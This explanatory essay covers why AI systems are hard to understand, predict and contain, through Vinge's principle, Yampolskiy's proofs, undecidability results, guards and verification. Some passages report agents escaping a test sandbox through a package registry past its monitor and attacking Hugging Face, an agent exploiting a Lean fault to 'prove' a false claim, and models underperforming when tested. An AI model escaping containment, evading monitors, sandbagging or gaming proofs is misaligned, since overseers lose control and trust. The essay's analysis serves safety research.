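# The limits of understanding and predicting AI systems, and whether developers can forecast their own models

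## What is claimed, and what the words mean

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers write a training procedure that finds the weights by repeated correction on a vast amount of data, rather than choosing them one by one. Many developers and researchers say that these systems may become too complex for humans to understand, predict or control. Some add that nobody can say where the technology will be in two or three years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these networks, says that people are already building increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding how they work, how they will act in unfamiliar situations, or how to control them reliably.

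This topic involves three claims: that people cannot understand AI systems, that they cannot predict them, and that they cannot control them. People often offer evidence for one claim as evidence for another, which is a mistake. For example, an engineer who cannot explain a model's answer may still know how often its answers are right.

The word "cannot" also has more than one meaning. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) uses it in the strongest sense, arguing that nobody can fully control advanced AI, even in principle. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who noticed that people call something impossible either because they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms or because they see no way to do it. Yudkowsky meant his own statements in the second, weaker sense, while Yampolskiy seeks a proof. Research can't overturn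 a proof, but a year of good research may well find a way where nobody saw one before. A developer who concedes that she does not know how her model works is describing the current state of research, which doesn't prove anything about what research could find.

### How a model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A single unit is easy to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which developers turn such a network into a product.

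In pre-training, the network receives text and produces guesses about how the text continues. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do.) Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the actual next word had probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which comes to about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average penalty over a large body of text is the loss, and lower is better. For every weight w, the training program computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss L, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

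w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Developers apply this rule to billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

After pre-training, a network continues text. If someone gives it an instruction, it will try to continue the instruction instead of following it, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) points out. So developers train it further, using good answers for it to imitate and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Elsewhere, it usually reflects what human judges prefer.

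Developers then put the model inside other software, the simplest example being a chat window. An agent is a model with tools. The surrounding software treats some of the model's text as commands, such as to search the web or run a program, carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task ends. The model's input at step fifty therefore depends on what it did in the first forty-nine steps and on how websites and other people's machines responded.

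After training, the developer has documents that describe the arrangement of the layers, the choice of data, the training code and the scoring rules, but none that explains the model's behaviour. In an ordinary program, a programmer chose each line and can usually give the reason for it. A model's weight has its value because that value, together with billions of others, lowered the loss or raised the score, and nobody ever had a reason for it in terms of the task. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of an image model. Its first layers may come to detect edges, and its deeper layers may combine those edges into faces, even though no engineer wrote an edge detector.

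A model's developers can read every weight, record every intermediate number and run the same input again as often as they like, which is far more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain. But the developers lack a translation of those numbers into terms a person can use.

Writing down how the model should behave and then training it towards that does not fill the gap either. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's answers, and only in the situations that training includes. Two networks can give the same good answers in those situations through different internal processes, then behave differently in a situation that training left out. Bowman similarly said that the techniques of 2023 could not guarantee that a model would behave appropriately in every plausible situation. Those techniques have improved a great deal since, but the scores are still based only on answers.

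### Understanding, prediction and control

Understanding a system means having an account of its workings that people can follow and that explains why the system does what it does. A printout of a model's weights and the arithmetic connecting them is complete and correct but fails the first condition because nobody can follow it, while "It learned that from the internet" fails the second because it explains almost nothing. Bowman thought that with hundreds of billions of connections, any precise explanation of a language model's behaviour would be too complex for a human. That may be so, but less precise explanations can also be useful. A physiologist's account of the heart as a pump leaves out nearly every molecule and still explains why blood moves. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what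 models do and what people know about how they do it.

To predict is to say in advance, better than chance, what a system will do or what a future system will be able to do. If a model picks one of four options, a blind guess at its choice is right a quarter of the time. But if the model is known to answer 90% of questions correctly, a forecaster can be right 90% of the time by always predicting the correct answer, and anyone who claims to know something about this particular model has to beat that figure. Predictions can also be probabilities, which can be judged only over many cases.

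Controlling a system means being able to keep it within chosen limits and to correct or stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on agents, and the report's principles correspond closely to these parts of control. "Least privilege" means that an agent gets no more access than its task requires, "interruptibility" means that people can halt it, and "human oversight" means that people are in a position to notice when it needs correcting.

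Other writers use "control" more broadly. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would do him good. That may serve him well, but he does not control the car if he cannot overrule it. Control is therefore distinct from good outcomes, and a person might reasonably want either without the other.

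Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends heavily on the word "fully". He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, but his argument is about the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. For such a system, he thinks people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI, and that partial safety does not count when human extinction is at stake. Someone can accept that complete safety is impossible and still think partial safety counts. Engineers accept small risks of disaster in dams and aircraft, and whether AI differs in kind depends on the stakes as much as on control.

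Familiar cases show that the three don't always occur together. Doctors gave aspirin for pain and fever for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. Until then, they could predict quite well what a tablet would do but could not say why. Their predictions rested on experience with many earlier patients, so the predictions were least reliable for a patient unlike any of those. Predictions about an AI model that rest only on testing have the same weakness.

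A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is the reverse case, because we understand it fully but can predict its wide swings only briefly. Students can derive its equations of motion from Newton's laws in an afternoon. But when it swings widely, two releases that differ very slightly soon follow quite different paths, because a small initial error d grows roughly as d × e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant for the motion. If the forecaster can tolerate an error D, the forecast holds for a time of about (1/λ) × ln(D/d). Since d is inside a logarithm, a measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only 6.9/λ to that time. An observer can still use conservation of energy to calculate a height that the lower weight will never exceed.

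Meteorologists understand much of the physics of hurricanes and can forecast a hurricane's track days ahead, accurately enough to guide evacuations, but they cannot change its course.

None of these cases is a perfect guide to AI. A computer has an off switch and a hurricane does not, which helps people trying to control AI. But a hurricane does not react to the forecast, whereas a model may detect that it is being tested and show less capability than it has, which Casper and colleagues treat as a practical problem for safety testing. The cases also leave open whether anyone can control a system without understanding or predicting it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) claims only that control gets easier as understanding grows, not that understanding is necessary.

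### What there is to predict

The claim that "nobody can predict these systems" is unclear unless we know what is being predicted. A capability is a task that a model can do when used in some way, even if nobody has yet seen it do so. Behaviour is what a model does in a given situation. A forecast may be about capabilities or behaviour, in one system or many, and the relevant evidence depends on which of these it covers.

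Suppose a company has asked an agent to repair its payroll program. A supervisor may want to know which file the agent will open next or which command it will run. Anyone who has the model's weights can run it on the same input and read the probability of each next word. The software then usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. To predict what the agent will do rather than watch it act, the supervisor would have to run a copy first. The copy is informative only while its inputs match the agent's, and the agent's inputs come from a world that does not repeat itself exactly.

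The company cares more about whether the wages come out right on Friday. The supervisor may have good reason to be confident about that outcome, based on how capable the agent is, how hard the job is, and how similar jobs went, even if she has no idea which files the agent will touch.

Average behaviour, by contrast, is how often an agent of this kind succeeds at such repairs, and how often it deletes something it should have left alone. Ordinary statistics can estimate these rates. If testers see a fault in 2% of 1,000 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. Rare faults are much harder to measure. A fault that never appears in 1,000 trials may still have a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean up to about 3,000 faults a day at a million daily uses. These estimates all assume that the trials resemble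 real use. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions.

Now suppose the company asks whether the developer's next model will be able to rewrite the whole payroll program unaided. Nobody can test that model because it doesn't exist yet. The developer has the record of earlier models and knows how much computing power and data it plans to use. Bowman held that a developer can use this information to forecast the next model's loss fairly precisely, but can hardly predict whether particular skills will appear.

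The broadest question is what the best systems from any developer will be able to do in two or three years. Inside knowledge of one training run helps less with this question, because the answer depends on several companies and governments, on investment and chip supply, and on ideas that nobody has had yet. The *International AI Safety Report* presents four scenarios for capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress, which were drawn up by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

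A developer might forecast a model's average behaviour to within a percentage point, have only a fair idea of what its next model will be able to do, and know little more than an informed outsider about what the world will be like in three years. Success or failure at one of these forecasts would be weak evidence about the others.

Forecasts of AI capability should also be kept separate from forecasts of its effects on jobs and the economy. The commentator Richard Hanania makes this distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have clearly been right, but is puzzled that so little growth or job loss has followed. His reading of the economic data is open to dispute, but the distinction holds even if he is wrong. Cost, law, habit and trust can keep a firm from reorganising itself around a model that can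 do a task, and Casper and colleagues name worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of agents. The absence of an economic boom is therefore weak evidence that a capability forecast failed.

### How people measure capability

Most forecasts of capability refer to one of a few measures. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or set of abilities, and that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. For example, a set of mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved is a benchmark. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers use benchmarks to compare models, track progress and find weaknesses, often at regular intervals during a model's development.

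A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. The best-known series of time-horizon estimates comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, warns that the series measures performance on benchmark tasks, and that real work is messier.

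A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. This gets round the trouble that a single benchmark is soon too easy to tell the best models apart, and that two models may never have taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. They suppose that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

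score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The formula treats capability as a single quantity, and Ho and colleagues say outright that this is not true of real models, some of which do better at code than their index would suggest and worse at images. They keep the assumption because it is simple and because the resulting rankings broadly match what users of the models report.

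## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

People can measure how capable a model is without knowing what it will do next. Some writers think that the better a system is at something, the less anyone can predict its actions. If they are right, part of the difficulty is logical, and more research won't remove it.

The argument began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, never wrote the story he had planned about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, opens its entry *Vingean uncertainty* with Vinge's account of this. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science fiction authors who extrapolated technology carefully had come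 to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

In *Vinge law*, Yudkowsky turned this complaint into the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can get around it to some extent. A novelist can spend a month on a reply that her detective gives in a second, and she knows who the murderer is before she plants the clues. But she can't have a character explain a working cure for a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

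### Vinge's principle

The same rule for real agents is called Vinge's principle. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* has it, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that an onlooker, without a computer, can name the exact move Deep Blue would make in any position.
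2. She is free to play whatever move she names.
3. If she did this throughout a game, she would play as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than she does.

These statements can't all be true. She can play any legal move, and Deep Blue plays better than she does, so there must be some positions in which she can't predict its move.

The argument covers only exact predictions, made without help, in any position that comes up. A weaker player may still be able to guess many of a stronger player's moves, give sensible odds on the rest, or say who will win. The argument also assumes that anyone who can name an action can perform it. This is true in chess but not in gymnastics, where a spectator may know every movement of a routine and be unable to do any of them. It also fails in very simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where someone who already plays perfectly cannot meet a better player,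 and so will never fail to predict a move because her opponent is more skilled.

Failing to predict a system is also poor evidence that it is smarter than the person trying to predict it. Two equally good chess players often surprise each other, and a player who picks moves by rolling dice is harder to predict than a master.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, by which he means a system smarter than any person. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

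The supposition doesn't say whether the person predicts all of the system's decisions or only some, and the proof works only if she predicts all of them. Someone who predicts only a few can't match the system's performance, so no contradiction arises. The proof therefore shows only that she will fail to predict at least one decision, which is compatible with her predicting 99 in 100.

Still, even a small error rate matters over a long sequence. If an observer has a 90% chance of predicting each move correctly, and the errors are independent, her chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Yampolskiy's claim is sound when he words it with "all", as he often does, for example when he says that nobody can learn to predict all the steps a superior intelligence would take towards a goal.

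He also concludes from this result that AI can never be 100% safe, which is a much bigger claim. To know that a system is safe, people need to know that it will never do certain things, but not which of the permitted things it will do. If a chess server rejects illegal moves, people can know that Deep Blue's next move on the board will be legal without being able to predict it. It may be impossible to build anything comparable for a superintelligence acting freely in the world, but that would need a separate argument.

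A different objection is that a person could predict the system by running a copy of it. One reader commented on Arbital that a person could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a second, without sleep, a person would need over 1,100 years to examine that many.

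She would then produce the same moves as Deep Blue without any idea why they were good. One could say that she and the written procedure together make up a player as strong as Deep Blue, and I think this is also the natural way to describe a person with a chess engine on her laptop.

On that description, anyone who can predict the system's moves can still play as well as it does. This no longer contradicts the definition of superintelligence, which compares the system with a person who has no copy of it. Arbital avoids the problem by limiting the principle to prediction "without machine aid", and Yampolskiy's proof needs the same limit. Developers do have machine aid, at least once they have built the system they want to copy.

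How much the missing time matters depends on what makes the system superior. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human one but faster. If it ran a million times faster, people would need nearly two years to retrace one minute of its thought, but they could take each step themselves. He doubted that superiority was only a matter of speed, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight. A person retracing the computation of a mind that was superior in more than speed might understand none of its reasoning, even if they got all the arithmetic right.

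The proof's conclusion also follows almost directly from its definition of "smarter than any person". If the phrase means "makes better decisions than any person could", it already implies that no unaided person would make all the same decisions. The proof is valid under that definition, but it doesn't establish whether such a system will exist or how many of its decisions would be surprising. If "smarter" means something else, the proof may fail. For example, a system might give exactly the answer a leading specialist would give, in every field at once. No single person could match it, but a large enough group of specialists could predict each of its answers.

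Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He claims only that its accuracy is limited, most severely for superintelligence in unfamiliar domains. In chess, for example, the model described in *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) assigns a probability to every possible move, using the values that strong chess programs give the moves and a profile of the player's skill. It relies on machines stronger than the human players it predicts, so it is no exception to Vinge's principle. An expanded version of the model made much sharper predictions, but it also assigned near-zero probability to some moves that players had made.

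### Predictable results and unpredictable moves

Chess players have ratings, calculated from their past results, and the Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into a forecast. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, her expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Anyone can make this forecast by looking up two numbers, without knowing how the pieces move. As the gap grows, the result becomes more predictable, while a weak player watching the game gets no better at naming the stronger side's moves.

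Someone can be sure who will win a chess game and still be unsure of every move that leads to the win. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an onlooker assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play much worse, because RandomBlue will sooner or later pick a bad move to which she gave a small chance. Her belief that Deep Blue will win therefore includes information missing from her probabilities, namely that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win.

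A move she thought unlikely is therefore probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the program has probably found something she missed, and she should raise her estimate of its chances of winning.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and offers the rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence. That may be reasonable for moves, but it is wrong for results, which become less surprising as the gap in skill widens. An onlooker who gave each side a 50% chance of winning learns log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, from the result. If she was 99% sure of the winner and was right, she learns only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits.

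The best-known surprising move by a machine was played in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. Some expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games, had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

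In a book extract published by Mind Matters, Robert Marks, who is sceptical of claims that machines are creative, accepts that the programmers probably did not anticipate the move. He adds that AlphaGo was still only playing Go, as they had trained it to do. Both points fit Vinge's principle, since the programmers could expect strong play without expecting this move.

But a strong player's strange move can be a mistake. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own, and some of AlphaGo's odd-looking replies were bad. Forecasts based on past results can also be badly wrong when a player faces a new kind of opponent. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that normally beats the best humans, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. A forecast based on KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would have given him almost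 no chance.

### What remains predictable

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, though he can't predict any of the turns. To predict their arrival, he needs to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

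A commenter on the essay points out that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is steadier than the actions that produce it because the heating responds to whatever pushes the temperature away from 20°C. The forecast therefore fails when a disturbance is too large for the heater, or the driver, to correct.

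Physical laws and the rules of a game also allow predictions that don't depend on the agent's goal. A bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however brilliant the player. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities for a world with dominant AI. For example, if our physics is right, no agent will send a message faster than light. Such predictions are reliable when we know the rules, but they leave many possibilities open. Our knowledge of the rules may also be wrong or incomplete, as it was for people in the tenth century, who would have ruled out much that happened in the twentieth.

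In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing agents. These forecasts are more informative than a speed limit, but they depend on assumptions about the agents' goals.

People can also judge some answers that they could not have predicted, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn, starting from 2, takes 23 attempts, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can be hopeless, while a computer can still check an answer in a fraction of a second. A person can therefore use a solver far better than herself without trusting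 it, as long as her problem has a check like this.

Many problems have no such check. No commentator could prove on the spot that AlphaGo's move 37 was good, and even AlphaGo's win didn't prove it, since a player can win despite a poor move. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who looks at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner and might not recognise it as a way to cool a room. If somebody built the machine, they could tell that it worked by feeling the cold air. But a check covers only the properties that the checker knows to look for, and they still wouldn't think to ask whether the gas inside was poisonous, as it was in many early refrigerators.

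### When the goal is unknown

Chess results are easy to predict partly because everyone knows what the players want. Greater skill makes an outcome more certain only to a forecaster who knows the goal that skill serves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has paid the stronger player to lose, and that she can always lose if she wants to. Her expected score is then 0.9 times the score her rating advantage alone would predict, which is 0.82 with a 400-point advantage and 0.89 with an 800-point advantage. However high her rating, her expected score cannot exceed 0.9.

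Yampolskiy acknowledges that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". The problem is worse with trained models, because developers choose the scoring rule but not what the model learns from it.

One response is to infer an agent's goal from the past results of its actions. Arbital suggests that if a short description covers the results so far, it may describe the agent's goal, and people can expect more of the same. But several goals usually fit the same record. Someone who has driven a friend to the airport ten times may want her to catch her flights, or may like the airport's restaurant. Both explanations lead to the same prediction until her flight leaves from a different airport.

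Another response is that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. If people found a well-designed alien machine, they could guess that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently, even with no idea what the power was for. Yampolskiy relies on instrumental convergence when he says that people can still make some predictions about the AIs they design. It gives some guidance, since an agent with almost any ambitious aim has a use for energy and money. But people can't use it to predict what the agent will do with them, which is what they most want to know. It also assumes that the system pursues a goal consistently, and a model that imitates many kinds of writer may not.

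Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they had written the search it used to examine possible continuations of a game. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that their knowledge of how the program searched justified their belief that it was "trying to win". To have the same grounds for confidence in a trained network, its developers would have to find out from its weights what it is aiming at, if anything.

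## What the theory of computation rules out

Some writers argue that it is impossible in general to know that a system is safe, even though this takes less than predicting everything the system does. They rely on a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number doesn't. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. A program of a few lines could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop, though mathematicians have been trying to settle the question since 1742.

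The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine in finite time, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such method exists. If someone did have a checker that was always right, a programmer could use it as part of another program, called Contrary here.

1. Contrary reads the text of some program.
2. It runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
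3. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Now the programmer gives Contrary its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author can look up her own book and then do the opposite of what is listed.

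Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Kang and Kim (2026) make the same point about safety in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. One successful attack proves that a program is unsafe, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is safe. Their example is the closed environment in which OpenAI ran a group of agents in July 2026. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents escaped through the package registry, a service for installing software, which was the only part connected to the internet. About 700 agents then attacked the company Hugging Face.

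In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. For example, no method can always tell whether a program answers "yes" to the input 7. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs M, discards the result, and then answers "yes" to any input. The new program answers "yes" to 7 if and only if M stops, so checking for that answer would reveal whether M stops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which works the same way for any other such behaviour.

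### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They assume the best case, in which people have an exact and reliable definition of harm. They describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program, T, and harms people once T has finished. T can't hurt anyone, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops, so a procedure that always recognised harmful programs would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no procedure can decide when to contain it.

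The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. T could be a few lines long, and the same reasoning applies to a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this. Nobody has proved that opening an app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that such "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. They may be right, but their reason is that learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to foresee, and the theorem doesn't support that claim.

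Their definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires a controller that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it run whenever it wouldn't. A controller that never lets the machine run fails only the second requirement. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider the same problem for guards, programs that inspect a language model's output before anyone uses it. If the model can produce any text, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Without such an algorithm, a guard can block every forbidden text only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones. People can therefore give up usefulness rather than safety, though Amer and colleagues caution that a blocked text might contain a warning somebody needed.

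### Ways around the theorem, and what they cost

Turing and Rice ruled out methods that work for every program, but their results don't prevent a developer from proving that a particular program is safe. The usual way is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that excludes the bad event. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because every legal bishop move from a white square ends on a white square. Checking the starting square and the rule for bishop moves proves this without examining every possible game.

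Melo and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Engineers then have to design the program around the proof, and proofs are slow to write. The 2009 proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with some 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools. Some safe programs will also be impossible to verify. Hasan (2026) proves in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that any fixed verifier that never approves a bad system will fail to approve good ones above some level of complexity.

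A proof can also be correct and still leave people unprotected. Kang and Kim note that a safety proof relies on a working proof checker, consistent axioms, a definition that captures what people meant by safety, and a mathematical description that matches the real machine. Even the proof checker can be faulty. The developers of Lean, which is widely used, recently fixed several faults that AI systems had helped to find, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to "prove" a false statement.

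Picking a single program helps less if that program can run any other, as many agents can. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that asks a computer to run one program and, if that program finishes, to run a dangerous one. Whether the agent is dangerous on a given input then depends on whether the first program stops. Restricting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't solve this if the list includes an interpreter for a general programming language, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

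Limiting how long a program can run also avoids these impossibility results. A single pass through a neural network always ends, because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. Melo and colleagues observe that if the input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. More practically, a judge program could inspect each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This doesn't require understanding the network, but somebody has to write the judge, and it covers only single outputs. An agent calls the network repeatedly, and the loop may never end even though each call does. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

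They also hold that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited too. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and do harm if T has finished by then. It stops on every input, yet whether any input makes it harmful depends on whether T ever stops. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable when an agent has limits on its context (the record it works from), on the size of the values in that context and on the running time of its tools, provided that the list of dangerous programs is decidable. Removing any one of these limits makes safety undecidable again. Real agents have all three, but a time limit may cut off a useful job, and it does not protect anyone if an agent writes a slow program that somebody later runs on another machine.

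People could also settle for an answer that is probably right. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. A guard may misjudge infinitely many texts, all so rare that no user ever encounters one. They recommend replacing rules such as "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. The attacker matters because a rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to what someone could find by searching. Franco and Gershenson imagine a string of 100,000 random-looking characters that makes an agent extremely dangerous. Nobody would type it by accident, so the measured failure rate would be close to zero, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

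A controller also doesn't have to predict harm if it can step in before the harm happens. It can easily contain HaltHarm, for example, by letting it run T for as long as necessary and blocking the harmful instruction if it ever comes. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can perfectly enforce a rule that names the harmful actions. But someone has to name those actions, and every route to the outside world has to pass through the monitor. In OpenAI's test environment, the route through the package registry bypassed the monitor.

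### From impossible to too expensive

For a system with limited memory, inputs and time, a correct answer always exists, but finding it can take far too long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 texts of ten words. A machine that checked a billion billion texts every second would need about 200 trillion times the age of the universe to check them all. A tester who can only run the system may have to check every one, because two systems can behave identically on every text but one.

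Someone who can read the weights may do better. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on their weighted sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If a verifier knew which units were active (passing on a positive number) and which were inactive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. For each pattern of active and inactive units, the verifier looks for an input that produces the pattern and breaks the desired rule. If no pattern has such an input, the rule is proven. But n units have up to 2^n patterns. Ten units have up to 1,024, and 300 units have up to about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

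*Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that researchers nevertheless used the Reluplex method to verify properties of 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, for a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The method first ignores the ReLU rule and solves the linear part of the problem, then considers the two states of a unit separately only where it has to. If it can show that no input with a particular setting of 20 units violates the property, it can skip all 2^280 patterns that share this setting.

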